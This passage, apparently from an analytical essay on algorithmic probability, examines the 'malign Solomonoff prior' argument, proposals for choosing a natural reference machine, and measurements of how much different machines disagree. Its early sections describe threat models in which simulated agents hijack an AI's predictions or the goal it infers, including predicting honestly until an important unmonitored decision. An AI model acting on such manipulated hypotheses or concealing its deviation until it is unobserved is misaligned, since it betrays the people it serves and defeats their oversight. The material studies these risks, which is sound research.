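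A reference machine with a short program for the laws of physics shortens the direct program and the simulation program by the same amount. A machine with a built-in pointer to the right planet would favor the direct program, but its designers would have to know the right planet in advance. Dai also supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion reconstructions of Predictoria, each with about the same weight as the original. Together, these would give the simulations an advantage of 40 bits.

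Xu considers choosing the machine at random, using historical details so precise that agents would hardly have the computing power to simulate them. No civilization could then count on a favorable machine. He notes that this assumes both that precise simulation is difficult for everyone and that agents in different universes can't coordinate.

Drawing one machine at random also gives designers more protection than averaging over all of them. Suppose the malign program is 100 bits shorter on one machine than on 1,023 others. A random draw picks that machine about 0.1 percent of the time. An average over all 1,024 priors gives the favorable machine 1/1,024 of the weight, so the malign program loses only 10 bits of its 100-bit advantage. A random draw helps little if the machines can simulate one another with short interpreters. With 20-bit interpreters, the malign program is never more than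 20 bits longer than on its best machine.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem doesn't depend on program lengths. In his example, people ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether they will be glad in ten years that they went to war with their alien neighbors. The oracle reasons that somebody may be running millions of simulations of this moment, each using little compute, so it is probably in one. It then predicts whatever the likely simulators would choose to show it. The simulators' influence comes from the number of simulations, rather than from short programs as in Christiano's version, so no choice of reference machine would prevent it.

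### Objections and replies

Simple reading rules start at the beginning of time, before any agents exist to control the output. Christiano replies that the direct program must also skip billions of years, to reach the moment when the camera starts. Large numbers can also have short descriptions, so specifying a late start may add little to a program's length. Any length that both routes share cancels out of the inequality.

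A more basic difficulty is that the universal prior is uncomputable. The blog post *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) points out that agents inside a program can simulate only computable universes, where nobody can use the exact prior. On this view, the agents can influence the exact prior but can't work out what influence they want. People in the universes they can simulate would use an approximation, and a practical one would favor fast programs. It would give almost no weight to a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it outputs anything, so the agents couldn't influence it.

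A reply under nostalgebraist's post compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess whom the government will trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. This shows that rough knowledge is sometimes enough for manipulation, but not that agents could predict a particular user well enough to match a long recording, which takes much more detail.

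Speed priors challenge the first step of the argument. If the penalty for running time is the logarithm of the number of steps, a run of 10^30 steps adds about 100 bits, enough to cancel the lead in the example above. But the direct program also simulates a universe, so the penalty applies to it too. A commenter on Wyeth's post adds that time limits usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, leaving only approximate models. Xu also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program can be malign. The fastest solution may be a short search for another program, and requiring that program to be fast could make the whole process slower. The program found may therefore have running time left to pursue an agent's other aims.

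Data provide a stronger defense for forecasts. In his review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth points out that in a computable world, malign agents can't keep making false predictions without losing their influence. If the source is deterministic and the direct program takes 500 bits, the limit on log loss means the predictor can assign the correct bit a probability below one in a million at most 25 times. The guarantee fails if the world reacts to the predictions, because a world that contains the exact predictor isn't computable. According to a reply to the review, agents could also predict honestly until they recognize an important decision on which the user will get no feedback.

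In her review of the same essay, Kosoy thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior to any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such an AI needs a bridge rule, which connects a description of the universe to what the AI observes, and malign hypotheses need fewer bits to specify theirs. Her alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, uses hypotheses about the universe that need no bridge rules. She expects this to remove the "astronomical" advantage of malign hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves. An AI could then refuse to act when plausible hypotheses disagree. According to one reply, if the AI ignores anything with less than a one-in-a-billion chance, this works only when the correct hypothesis is within 30 bits of the malign ones.

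Wyeth adds that Adversaria must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power, and contain agents who care a great deal about other universes. He also argues that Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, because moments that are simple to specify become rarer over time. Dai answers that the simulators can keep restarting their simulations from the latest state of the real Predictoria. Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Matolcsi also doubts that it matters in the real world, at least in the intermediate term.

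### When the AI reads its goal from the prior

An AI that already has a utility function can discount a malign hypothesis without refuting it. Matolcsi recommends weighing each possibility by its stakes as well as its probability. Suppose an AI is 99.9 percent sure that it is in a small simulation, but its decision would affect a billion times as much if it were in the real world. The real-world possibility then counts about a million times as much as the simulation, so the AI should act as if it were in the real world.

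This remedy needs a utility function to measure the stakes. If the AI is still using the prior to find out what Alice wants, a malign hypothesis can supply that function as well as the forecast. It could correctly reproduce the record of which mornings she watered her plants, then attribute to her whatever goal suits the agents. The limit of 25 bad predictions doesn't protect against this, because the AI reads the goal only once. A slightly different reference machine could also reverse the malign hypothesis's lead of 2 to 12 bits, so the choice of machine might determine whether the AI serves Alice or the agents.

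Xu discusses an extreme case, credited to Christiano, in which a desperate humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Hardly any decision would be more worth influencing, so Xu expects the utility function to represent the values of some simulated universe. It might include a fraction of human values if the agents in that universe bargain with other civilizations. Relying on QACI or Christiano's hypothetical human would be less reckless, but both are exposed to the same kind of influence.

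The uncomputability of the prior also protects goals less than it protects forecasts, because a designer can define a goal by the exact prior and the AI can reason about the prior without computing it. Christiano says he has such systems in mind. These systems could exist in a computable universe, so agents elsewhere could in principle simulate them. The agents would still have to predict what the AI concludes about the prior, which partly depends on their own actions.

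Christiano's preferred remedy is a better prior. He thinks malign hypotheses do well because the standard prior is poor and an intelligent agent could improve on it just by thinking. For instance, the agent could ignore all programs that contain no decision-makers. If describing the agent takes fewer bits than its improved prior saves, the original prior will favor the agent's predictions. He worries about the same effect in neural networks, whose training also favors some hypotheses over others. He hopes designers can learn a prior good enough that such agents have no advantage.

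The inequality shows why this could work. If Alice's AI already gave her recording the share q, the direct hypothesis would take only log2(1/q) bits, and the malign one would be longer by E. Choosing a prior's weights is another way of choosing a machine, so Christiano's remedy amounts to finding a machine with the right knowledge built in. He would judge a prior by the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, but nobody can yet write those beliefs down.

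## Proposals for a natural reference machine

Many of the difficulties described so far would disappear if a principle singled out one reference machine with no arbitrary bias. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls the search for such natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. A modest version of the search would be to list desirable properties, collect the machines that have each one, and show that some machines have them all, while a more ambitious version would be to find the single best machine.

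Two earlier cases serve as tests for any proposal. One is the dogmatic machine, which makes AIXI keep Alice's tap shut to avoid a punishment nobody has observed. The other is the choice between her two candidate goals, plant health (h) and time spent tending (t). On machine U, h takes 40 bits and t takes 45, so a shift of a few bits can change which goal the AI pursues. The calculations below are original unless the text names a source.

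### Machines that imitate one another at random

U_bad is much harder to imitate than U_nice. Müller suggested that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, and he tried to use this to rank all universal machines.

His method uses the fact that a machine that has read one bit then behaves like another machine. U_bad, for example, becomes U_nice after reading a 1. If a machine is universal, at least one of its two possible successors is too. A random walk starts at any universal machine and feeds in one bit at a time. If both successors are universal, the walk chooses between them with equal probability, and if only one is, it moves to that one. From U_bad it always moves to U_nice, because a 0 leads to a machine that can print only the million coin tosses. Returning to U_bad would require the random bits to form an interpreter about a million bits long.

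If the walk spent a fixed positive share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would form a stationary distribution. One could then average the universal priors of all machines, using the shares as weights, without anybody having to choose a machine. Müller proved that no such distribution exists:

1. Build a machine M_1 that cuts its input into blocks of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on. If it finds a block of only zeros, it runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine. If it finds none, it prints a 1 for each complete block.
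2. Let M_2 be what M_1 becomes after one block that isn't all zeros, M_3 what it becomes after two such blocks, and so on. All of these machines are universal, because a block of zeros always leads to the ordinary machine. They all differ, because M_i prints i − 1 ones on the empty input.
3. A random block of i bits is all zeros with probability 2^(−i). The walk therefore gets from M_i to M_(i+1) with probability 1 − 2^(−i), which is 1/2 for the first step, 3/4 for the second and 7/8 for the third.
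4. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.2887, so a walk that reaches M_1 has at least that chance of following the chain forever.

Every universal machine can imitate M_1, so the walk can enter the chain from anywhere. In the long run, a walk that can get lost in the chain spends a zero share of its time at any particular machine. Müller compares M_1 to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

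A stationary distribution does exist for some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, one chooses a machine U and a short string u, and admits only machines that reset to U whenever u appears in their input. Random input keeps producing u, so the walk keeps returning to U. The version of U in the set gets a weight of at least 2^(−|u|), which is a quarter if u has two bits.

But somebody has to choose U and u, and the construction doesn't require U to be reasonable. Suppose u is 00 and U is U_bad, with U_nice's interpreters written so that they never contain 00. U_bad's version then gets at least a quarter of the weight. Half the time, the next bit is 0 and leads to a machine that prints the million coin tosses on the empty input. Müller defines a string's probability as the total weight of the machines that print it on the empty input, so this string has a probability of at least 1/8.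 This is hardly better than its probability under U_bad, which was slightly over one half. A set can be built around a dogmatic machine in the same way.

### Renaming the strings

Müller has a second proof, which covers many sets of machines. A renaming is a computable one-to-one rule that replaces each output string with another, for example by flipping all its bits. Suppose a set has a stationary distribution and contains the renamed version of each of its machines. Müller shows that each string then has the same probability as its new name. If the renaming flips bits, 10111 is as probable as 01000. If the same holds for enough renamings to turn any string into infinitely many others, infinitely many strings must share one probability. That probability can only be zero, so the set cannot have a stationary distribution after all. The set of all universal machines contains every renamed version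 of its machines, so it has no stationary distribution.

Renaming also prevents any smaller set of machines from being uniquely natural. If a set has a stationary distribution, the set of its renamed machines also has one, which assigns the same probabilities to different strings.

One renaming swaps the strings for Alice's goals h and t and leaves all others unchanged. If a set of machines with a stationary distribution allows this renaming, h and t have exactly the same probability. If the set doesn't allow it, one goal may be more probable, but only because whoever chose the set treated the two strings differently.

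Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. In his example, two people describe the state of a box of gas as a string. One lists the particles' positions first, the other lists their velocities first, and a computable renaming converts one description into the other. Any measure of complexity must be applied to one of these descriptions, and he sees no neutral way to choose between them.

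He argues for this conclusion but doesn't prove it, and it is too strong in one respect. No rule that treats all renamings alike can single out one machine, because the renamed machine would satisfy the rule equally well. But a rule could treat renamings differently according to the length of the program they require. Exchanging positions and velocities takes a short program, so it changes every complexity only a little. Giving a million coin tosses a one-bit name takes a long one, because the program must contain the tosses. Allowing only short renamings would therefore exclude U_bad, although measuring their length would itself require a machine.

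Müller's pessimism seems right for close contests. A renaming that exchanges h and t needs little more than their two programs, or about 85 bits, and many ordinary changes of data format need more. Any limit on length loose enough to allow those changes would therefore also allow the exchange.

### Short interpreters

Hutter's short compiler assumption states that for any two natural systems, a short interpreter on the first can run every program written for the second. Rathmanner and Hutter turn this into a test by calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some machine that everybody has agreed to use. They concede that there is no such agreement and that choosing the most natural candidate would be circular. They think having a fixed point of reference matters more than having the best one.

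Rathmanner and Hutter also give an informal reason to think the problem is manageable. Someone could invent a language in which the letter j prints a long random string, but the compiled program would still have to contain the whole string. They therefore regard a simple processor's assembly language, the readable form of its instructions, as fairly unbiased. On their account, a machine is natural if it doesn't make arbitrary, intuitively complex strings look simple.

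The test easily excludes U_bad, but a limit of a few hundred bits could still admit the dogmatic machine. A limit strict enough to exclude it would probably exclude most everyday programming languages too, since their interpreters are longer. A person who read the machine's specification would notice the threat and reject it, so informal judgment does better than the numerical test here.

Neither the test nor informal judgment helps with Alice's goals. To protect h's lead of 5 bits, the test would have to limit interpreters to 2 bits in each direction. Informal judgment doesn't help because people care about both goals, and a language with a built-in command for either would look normal.

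Without an agreed machine, requiring natural machines to have short interpreters for one another does not single out one collection of machines. Suppose we take a collection of ordinary machines that passes this test and give each one a command that prints Müller's million coin tosses. The altered machines also pass, because each interpreter can use the command of the machine it runs on. Choosing between the two collections requires some other principle.

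### The smallest machine

Deliberately biasing a reference machine usually makes it larger, which suggests choosing the smallest or simplest universal machine. The dogmatic machine, for example, consists of an ordinary machine plus a threat, so deleting the threat should leave a smaller machine.

The size of a Turing machine could mean its number of internal states, its number of tape symbols, or the number of entries in its table of rules. Yurii Rogozhin's 1996 collection of small universal machines includes one with 2 states and 18 symbols, one with 24 states and 2 symbols, and one with 4 states and 6 symbols. The first has the fewest states, the second has the fewest symbols, and the third has the smallest table, with 24 entries compared with 36 for the first and 48 for the second.

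With such tiny machines, the input has to specify most of the computation. Programs must be written in wasteful encodings, which can make a long program many times longer. The invariance theorem doesn't cover a machine that lengthens programs by more than a constant.

John Tromp's binary lambda calculus avoids this problem. The lambda calculus is a notation from the 1930s in which everything is a function. In Tromp's code, 00 begins a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a variable is a row of 1s followed by a 0. The number of 1s shows which enclosing function the variable belongs to, counting outwards. An interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, takes little more than 200 bits.

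Tromp also devised a code for combinatory logic, which has no variables. It builds every program from two basic functions, K and S, with codes of 00 and 01, and uses a 1 to apply one expression to another. The two codes are about equally elegant, but they disagree about two of the simplest possible functions:

| Function | Lambda code | Bits | Combinator code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return the first of two inputs | 0000110 | 7 | 00 | 2 |
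| return the second of two inputs | 000010 | 6 | 10100 | 5 |

Suppose an AI must decide whether Alice prefers the first or the second of two plans, and the two hypotheses differ only in code length. The lambda code favors the second plan by 2 to 1, and the combinator code favors the first by 8 to 1. Even within the lambda code, counting the enclosing functions from the outside in would swap the two lengths and reverse the odds.

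A rule for choosing between the codes would need to measure the size of a whole language, which requires describing that language in another one. Measuring each machine on itself doesn't work, because a machine needs no extra bits to simulate itself, so all machines get the same score.

A fixed smallest machine would still protect against the dogmatic machine, since nobody could add a threat without making the machine larger. However, nobody has proved that the smallest machine has no accidental harmful bias. A short program might describe a world in which pulling the first of two levers ends all reward, and a convention like the one in the table could make this world twice as probable as the one in which pulling the second lever ends all reward.

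A small machine may also not suit the world an agent has to act in. Legg and Veness expect a simple reference machine to emphasize small mathematical, abstract and logical problems, because those have the shortest programs. For an intelligence test aimed at real tasks, they would prefer a complex machine that closely resembles the structure of the real world, but such a machine is much harder to develop.

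### Learning the machine

Solomonoff came to see the choice of machine as a way to encode prior knowledge. His *Algorithmic Probability* discusses subjectivity as a characteristic of his method, alongside completeness, incomputability and diversity. On this view, a person who has studied physics should use a machine on which the laws of physics have short programs, just as a statistician starts from what earlier studies found. A good machine reflects its user's experience, so two people with different experience may reasonably use different machines.

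Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, propose learning a natural reference machine. They treat Occam's razor as an instruction rather than a fact about the world. The claim that simple explanations tend to be true can't hold on every reference machine, so they look for one on which it does, where both the environment and good policies have short programs.

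Their procedure generalizes the idea behind expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating unobserved values using the current settings and adjusting the settings to fit the estimate. Here the settings are the reference machine. An agent could use its current machine to judge which policies are good, give those policies shorter codes, and repeat.

Whether this corrects a dogmatic machine depends on where the judgments come from. Suppose each round multiplies a policy's weight by the reward the agent expects from it. On the dogmatic machine, the agent expects a reward of 0.05 a day from leaving the tap shut and less than 0.01 from opening it. Each round multiplies the odds for leaving it shut by more than 5, so ten rounds multiply them by more than 9.7 million. The agent never opens the tap, so it collects no evidence against its estimates, and learning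 makes the machine worse. Records from a garden where somebody else opened the tap would supply that evidence and stop the machine from getting worse.

The method also needs a measure of what makes a program good. An agent that receives rewards from outside has one, but an AI trying to find out whether Alice cares about h or t doesn't, because the measure of a good policy is what it is looking for. If the AI counts a program as good when it predicts Alice's behavior, h and t do equally well, which gives the procedure no basis for shortening either.

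### Averaging over every machine

If no machine deserves to be singled out, one could average over all of them. Young calls this Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction. It gives each universal machine U a positive weight H(U) and uses the prior

P(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x),

where P_U is the universal prior on U. No program can decide in general which machines are universal, so nobody can compile a list of exactly those machines. Young proves that this doesn't matter, because adding machines that aren't universal leaves the set of possible averages unchanged.

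His proof that these averages are exactly the ordinary universal priors has two directions. One is fairly intuitive, since an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. For the other, take any universal prior ξ and any average c over all the machines. Since c is one of the hypotheses in ξ, it has a positive weight there. Choose a positive number δ smaller than that weight, subtract δ · c from ξ, and rescale what is left to get a new universal prior ξ′. Then

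ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c,

which writes ξ as an average in which every machine has a positive weight. Somebody therefore still has to choose the weights H.

Averaging helps because data can change the weights. Suppose the data are separate documents in no particular order. Each document multiplies a machine's weight by the probability that machine gives the document. If V gives each document 8 times the probability that U does, ten documents shift the odds towards V by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. Young shows that if the documents come from a machine with initial weight H, the average's total log loss exceeds that machine's by at most log2(1/H) bits. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits however many documents there are, so the extra loss per document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows.

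The weights determine whether this protects an agent from dogma. If the dogmatic machine has 0.1 percent of the total weight and the others are ordinary, AIXI opens the tap, because doing so risks only about a thousandth of its expected reward. If the dogmatic machine has 99 percent, AIXI leaves the tap shut, but suitable records can quickly reduce that machine's weight. With an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic machine gives a record in which someone opens the tap and is rewarded at most about a hundredth of the probability that an ordinary machine gives it. The records are independent, so each one shifts the odds by the same factor, and two of them turn odds of 99 to 1 for the dogmatic machine into about 100 to 1 against it.

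Averaging doesn't produce a compromise between Alice's goals. In the earlier example, h and t took 40 and 45 bits on U, and 50 and 35 bits on V. With equal weights on the two machines, the odds are

(2^(−45) + 2^(−35)) / (2^(−40) + 2^(−50)) = 32 to 1 for t.

V favors t much more strongly than U favors h, and a goal's average depends mostly on the machine on which it is shortest. Giving V only about 3 percent of the weight is enough to rank t above h, so a small change in the weights can reverse the result.

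Data can settle such a contest for reasons unrelated to Alice's values. Suppose the documents are news articles that often mention working hours, and V has a built-in command for amounts of time. V will predict the articles better, gain weight, and make t the more probable goal. The articles have then changed the AI's estimate of what Alice wants, though none of them is about her. The update is correct for predicting further articles, but treating it as evidence about her values requires assuming that people tend to want what others write about.

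### Conclusions that hold on every machine

The remaining option is to stop looking for a natural machine and accept only conclusions that don't depend on which machine is chosen. Müller takes this approach in physics and restates it in *Realism about the external world*, a 2026 exchange with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen.

Müller defends algorithmic idealism, a theory in which the chances of what an observer experiences next depend on the observer's current state, not on a place in a physical world. That state is a string of bits, and the universal prior gives the probability of each possible next bit. Müller counts a claim as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine, provided that the machine stays fixed as the string grows. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 is almost certain on every universal machine. Predictions must also hold under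 a change of encoding, such as flipping every bit, although Müller now allows only encodings that preserve which states can follow which.

"Long enough" has no exact definition. Müller compares this to approximations in physics that require some quantity to be small but set no exact threshold, and he relies on the practice of algorithmic information theory. McQueen's objections concern other parts of the theory, such as what its probabilities are probabilities of. But the vagueness matters, because an observer's state at any moment is a finite string, and for any finite string some universal machine makes any chosen continuation probable. Taken literally, the rule therefore does not predict what a particular observer will see next. Müller can still make claims about the long run, and about a particular observer if he excludes strange machines by judgment.

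Requiring all machines to agree is a sensible standard for a scientific theory, which can leave a question open where they disagree, but an AI's goal has to settle those cases too. Some machine can reverse the result of any comparison, so this requirement would leave every comparison undecided. It would also fail to determine what AIXI should do, since for any computable policy there is a dogmatic machine on which AIXI follows it.

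Designers could relax the rule by requiring only the machines in a limited set to all agree before the AI acts. The AI would then act if one goal had a large enough lead, but might hold back if the lead were only 5 bits. Someone must still choose the set, but adding a doubtful machine can only make the AI hold back more often.

However, holding back isn't neutral. If the machines disagree about irrigation and the AI leaves the watering to Alice, it does what t recommends. Similarly, if the set contains one dogmatic machine for "never open the tap", the machines will disagree about opening it, and the AI will keep the tap shut, just as it would if the dogmatic machine were the only one.

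## How far real machines and languages disagree

If no principle singles out one machine, designers will probably use an ordinary one and hope that other ordinary machines would give similar results. In a 1965 remark quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He also doubted that anyone could pick one machine without being openly arbitrary. A few hundred bits are negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, but 300 bits change a weight in a prior by a factor of about 10^90.

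Researchers have since measured some of these differences. The calculations below are original unless the text names a source.

### The size of an interpreter

Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, compared the sizes of self-interpreters, programs that run other programs written in the same language. The self-interpreter is 210 bits long in his lambda code, 263 in his combinator code, and 1,269 in Brainfuck, a language with only eight instructions. Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine, from *The Emperor's New Mind*, takes 5,495 bits.

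The length of a self-interpreter indicates how concise a language is, but it isn't a compiler constant. A designer can also make a self-interpreter very short by building the interpreter into the language. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* describes a language, Keraia, whose self-interpreter is 6 bits long because its interpreter is built in.

The compiler constant depends on interpreters that run one machine's programs on another. In what Tromp calls the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem, complexities in the lambda code exceed those in the combinator code by at most 130 bits. He states without proof that the limit in the other direction is 617 bits. He also wrote a lambda code interpreter in 650 bytes of C for the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Justine (2022) wrote one in 383 bytes for ordinary PC processors. In the opposite direction,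 woodrush's *LambdaLisp* presents an interpreter for the programming language LISP written as a single lambda term.

| Language to imitate | Interpreter written in | Bits | Largest change in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinator code | Lambda code | 130 | 10^39 |
| Lambda code | Combinator code | 617 | 10^186 |
| Lambda code | PC processor code | 3,064 | 10^922 |
| Lambda code | C | 5,200 | 10^1,565 |
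| LISP, with many features | Lambda code | 163,654 | 10^49,265 |

Kolmogorov's estimate fits the two tiny languages, but the known interpreters for larger ones are well outside it. All these figures are upper limits, because somebody may find a shorter interpreter. Tromp's first translation of his combinator interpreter into combinators took 536 bits, and better translation methods reduced it to 263.

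Some tiny languages have no compiler constant. Stay's example is Iota, in which every program must form a complete binary tree. This rules out a growing share of bit strings as they get longer, so the number of extra bits needed to store arbitrary data grows slowly with the data's length. By his count of the trees, a million-bit string needs about 30 extra bits, and there is no upper limit as strings get longer.

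### Small changes to one language

Minor design choices can also change program lengths. Gregory Chaitin built several dialects of LISP to measure the constants in his theorems. One of his routines reads a string in which every bit appears twice and stops at the pair 01. In the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, this routine takes 20 characters of 7 bits each, or 140 bits. In the alternative version, it needs two more pairs of parentheses and takes 168 bits. Those four extra characters change a weight by a factor of about 268 million. In the book version, the corresponding constant is 469 bits.

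Longer programs can differ by more. Chaitin used a 2,872-bit LISP program to prove a theorem about the complexity of pairs, and Tromp's equivalent in the lambda code takes 2,288 bits. Tromp notes that Chaitin also had a 2,104-bit version, which is shorter than the lambda program but required adding another built-in command to his LISP.

Chaitin's LISP also gives a figure for how much designers could prove about a rival goal. According to another version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, a formal system of complexity N cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above N + 4,872 bits. Any formal system the designers use therefore limits how complex they can prove t to be.

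### Counting what small machines print

A string of 12 bits is far shorter than any interpreter in the table, so the invariance theorem guarantees almost nothing about its complexity. Delahaye and Zenil (2007), in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, looked for a measure that doesn't depend on a single universal machine. They ran large numbers of very small machines and counted how often each short string appeared in the output. A string that makes up 1/32 of the output, for example, gets an estimated complexity of 5 bits.

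Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and samples of up to 100,000 of the 2,985,984 machines with three states. They also ran cellular automata with a single row of cells. There are 256 rules that update a cell using one neighbor on each side, and 65,536 that use two on the left and one on the right. The rankings changed little when they varied the number of steps, the inputs and the sample sizes. They conjectured that all such models converge on one distribution as the classes grow.

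*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* measures the agreement between the 4,096 Turing machines and the 256 simplest automata with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation is 1 for strings of 2 or 3 bits, 0.44 for 6 bits and 0.80 for 12 bits.

These correlations are for groups of strings, each containing a string, its reversal and the versions of both with every bit flipped. Without the grouping, the two models' rankings differ even for 3-bit strings. The string 001 ranks sixth of eight among the automata but last among the Turing machines, which print it about a fifth as often as its reversal, 100. Grouping hides such differences. It would also hide a difference in how the models rank a goal and its opposite if flipping every bit of one code gave the other. At 12 bits, the comparison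 covers only 11 of the 1,056 possible groups.

The same paper proposes to call a model natural if its ranking agrees with the shared distribution at the 1 percent significance level. The correlation of 0.44 passes this test, but significance only shows that the agreement is unlikely to be chance. If the ranks scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, a correlation of 0.44 means the models put about one pair of strings in three in opposite orders. At 0.80, it is about one pair in five. The share of pairs in opposite orders matters more than the correlation when choosing between two candidate goals.

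Zenil and Delahaye (2009) found much less agreement in a later test, reported in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*. They used 2,000 three-state Turing machines, 2,000 automata of the larger class and 2,000 Post tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end.

| Models compared | 4-bit strings | 6-bit strings | 7-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
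| Turing machines and automata | 0.37 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Turing machines and tag systems | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Automata and tag systems | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0 |

Part of the drop probably comes from ranking strings individually instead of in groups, and part from using samples of larger classes. Zenil and Delahaye also counted strings in human genes and in files from a hard drive. For 4-bit strings, the correlation between these two sources was 0.67, higher than between any two machine models. The string 1010 ranked third of sixteen for the automata but fifteenth for the files.

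### Adding a fifth state

Later enumerations used Turing machines with a halting state, so each output had a definite end. According to *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), 6,088 of 20,000 runs of two-state machines halted, as did 4,294,368 of 15,059,072 runs of three-state machines. The three-state machines printed only 128 of the 254 strings of up to 7 bits.

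In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues extended the count to the approximately 26.6 trillion machines with five states. By using symmetries and skipping machines that obviously never halt, they finished in 18 days on 25 processors. They stopped any machine still running after 500 steps. To test this limit, they ran a sample of 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500.

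The five-state machines printed 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits, while the four-state machines printed 1,832. The estimated complexity of a single bit is 2.5 bits, and that of 0000 is about 7.9 bits. Many 12-bit strings have an estimated complexity of 32 bits or more, because a halting machine has to determine where the string ends as well as what it contains.

Among the 1,832 strings that both classes print, the rank correlation is 0.93. A string's complexity differs by at most 5.02 bits between the two classes, and by at most 2.8 bits for the most frequent quarter of strings. The strings that changed rank most had tied near the bottom of the four-state list. For example, 010111110 moved from about place 1,625 to about 837. Some shorter strings also change places, such as 000100 and 101001.

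A difference of 5 bits is small compared with the sizes of the interpreters above, but Alice's plant-health goal h leads t by just 5 bits. If one string became 5 bits simpler and another 5 bits more complex, the odds between them would change by a factor of about 1,000.

### Agreement by design

Soler-Toscano and colleagues discuss the objection that some agreement is inevitable because every four-state machine is also a five-state machine with one unused state. They reply that there are far more five-state machines, and that the 1,832 strings from the smaller class are less than 2 percent of the strings from the larger one. Adding a state could have changed the ranking completely but did not.

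The overlap is much larger than this reply suggests. A state other than the starting one is never used if no other state's rules lead to it. In a five-state machine, the other four states have eight rules between them, and 18 of the 22 possible settings of each rule avoid the state in question. The probability that all eight avoid it is (18/22)^8, or about 20 percent. The probability that at least one of the four non-starting states is unused in this way is about 64 percent, so nearly two thirds of five-state machines do exactly what some machine with four or fewer states does. The correlation of 0.93 therefore mostly compares a class of machines with a larger class that repeats its behavior.

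The different kinds of machine also all work on rows of 0s and 1s, apply a few local rules, and start from a blank or nearly blank row. In most of the experiments, the researchers ran each machine once on a background of 0s and once on a background of 1s, which makes a string about as common as the same string with its 0s and 1s swapped. Repetitive strings are easy to produce under these conditions, so their place at the top of the rankings is little evidence of how common they would be on machines with different designs.

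Flipping every second bit that the two-state Turing machines print illustrates Müller's renaming argument. In the original class, 000 appears about 9 times as often as 010, and the flip reverses this ratio. The flip needs only a very short program, yet it changes the odds between these strings by more than 6 bits. Nothing in the theory makes the original outputs more correct than the flipped ones.

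Defenders can answer that nobody would choose the altered class except to make this point. Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems were not designed to agree, so any agreement between them is some evidence of a common order. Soler-Toscano and colleagues quote Chaitin, who took this view in a report on Zenil's doctoral thesis. He wrote that the theory's dependence on the machine turns out in practice "not to be as serious as was previously assumed".

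The evidence that the method gives similar results under different models is mixed. Soler-Toscano and colleagues cite the 2009 comparison with automata and tag systems as support, but most of the correlations in it are close to zero. The experiments support the narrower claim that several commonly used models agree on which strings are extremely simple. They don't show that the models agree about the middle of the ranking, where two serious candidates for a goal are more likely to fall.

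### A language fitted to people

Psychologists have tried giving up universality to get a measure they can calculate. In *LT²C²*, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) define a "language of thought" with two instructions, one that prints a bit and one that repeats a piece of program n times. A computer can find the shortest program in this language for any string in a reasonable time. The language can't capture hidden patterns such as the digits of pi, which Romano and colleagues consider an advantage because people don't notice those patterns either.

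In the basic setting, printing a bit adds 1 to a program's total, and repeating something n times adds log10(n). Printing 1001001001 bit by bit gives a total of 10. Printing "100" three times and then "1" gives about 4.5. The best program prints a 1, then prints "two 0s and a 1" three times, for a total of about 3.8.

Changing how much complexity repetition adds can change which of two strings is simpler. In the basic setting, 1001001001 is simpler than 01101, which has a complexity of 4.3. If repetition adds five times as much, their complexities are 6.4 and 5, and 01101 is the simpler one. The invariance theorem doesn't limit such differences, because this language can't simulate other machines.

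Romano and colleagues asked 38 people with programming experience to produce random sequences by pressing two keys, in four blocks of 120 presses. Their sequences had an average complexity of 48.4, compared with 53.0 for a standard random number generator and 53.9 for atmospheric noise. A predictor based on the language was right about the next key 56 percent of the time. Fitting its settings to each person's first 80 presses raised this to 58 percent on the last 80, but 40 presses were in both sets.

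The best settings varied widely from person to person, which fits Romano and colleagues' hypothesis that everyone uses their own machine. An AI could fit a language to the patterns Alice produces, but the resulting machine would predict her key presses, and a goal that is short in that language might not be one she holds.

### Leads of 5, 50 and 500 bits

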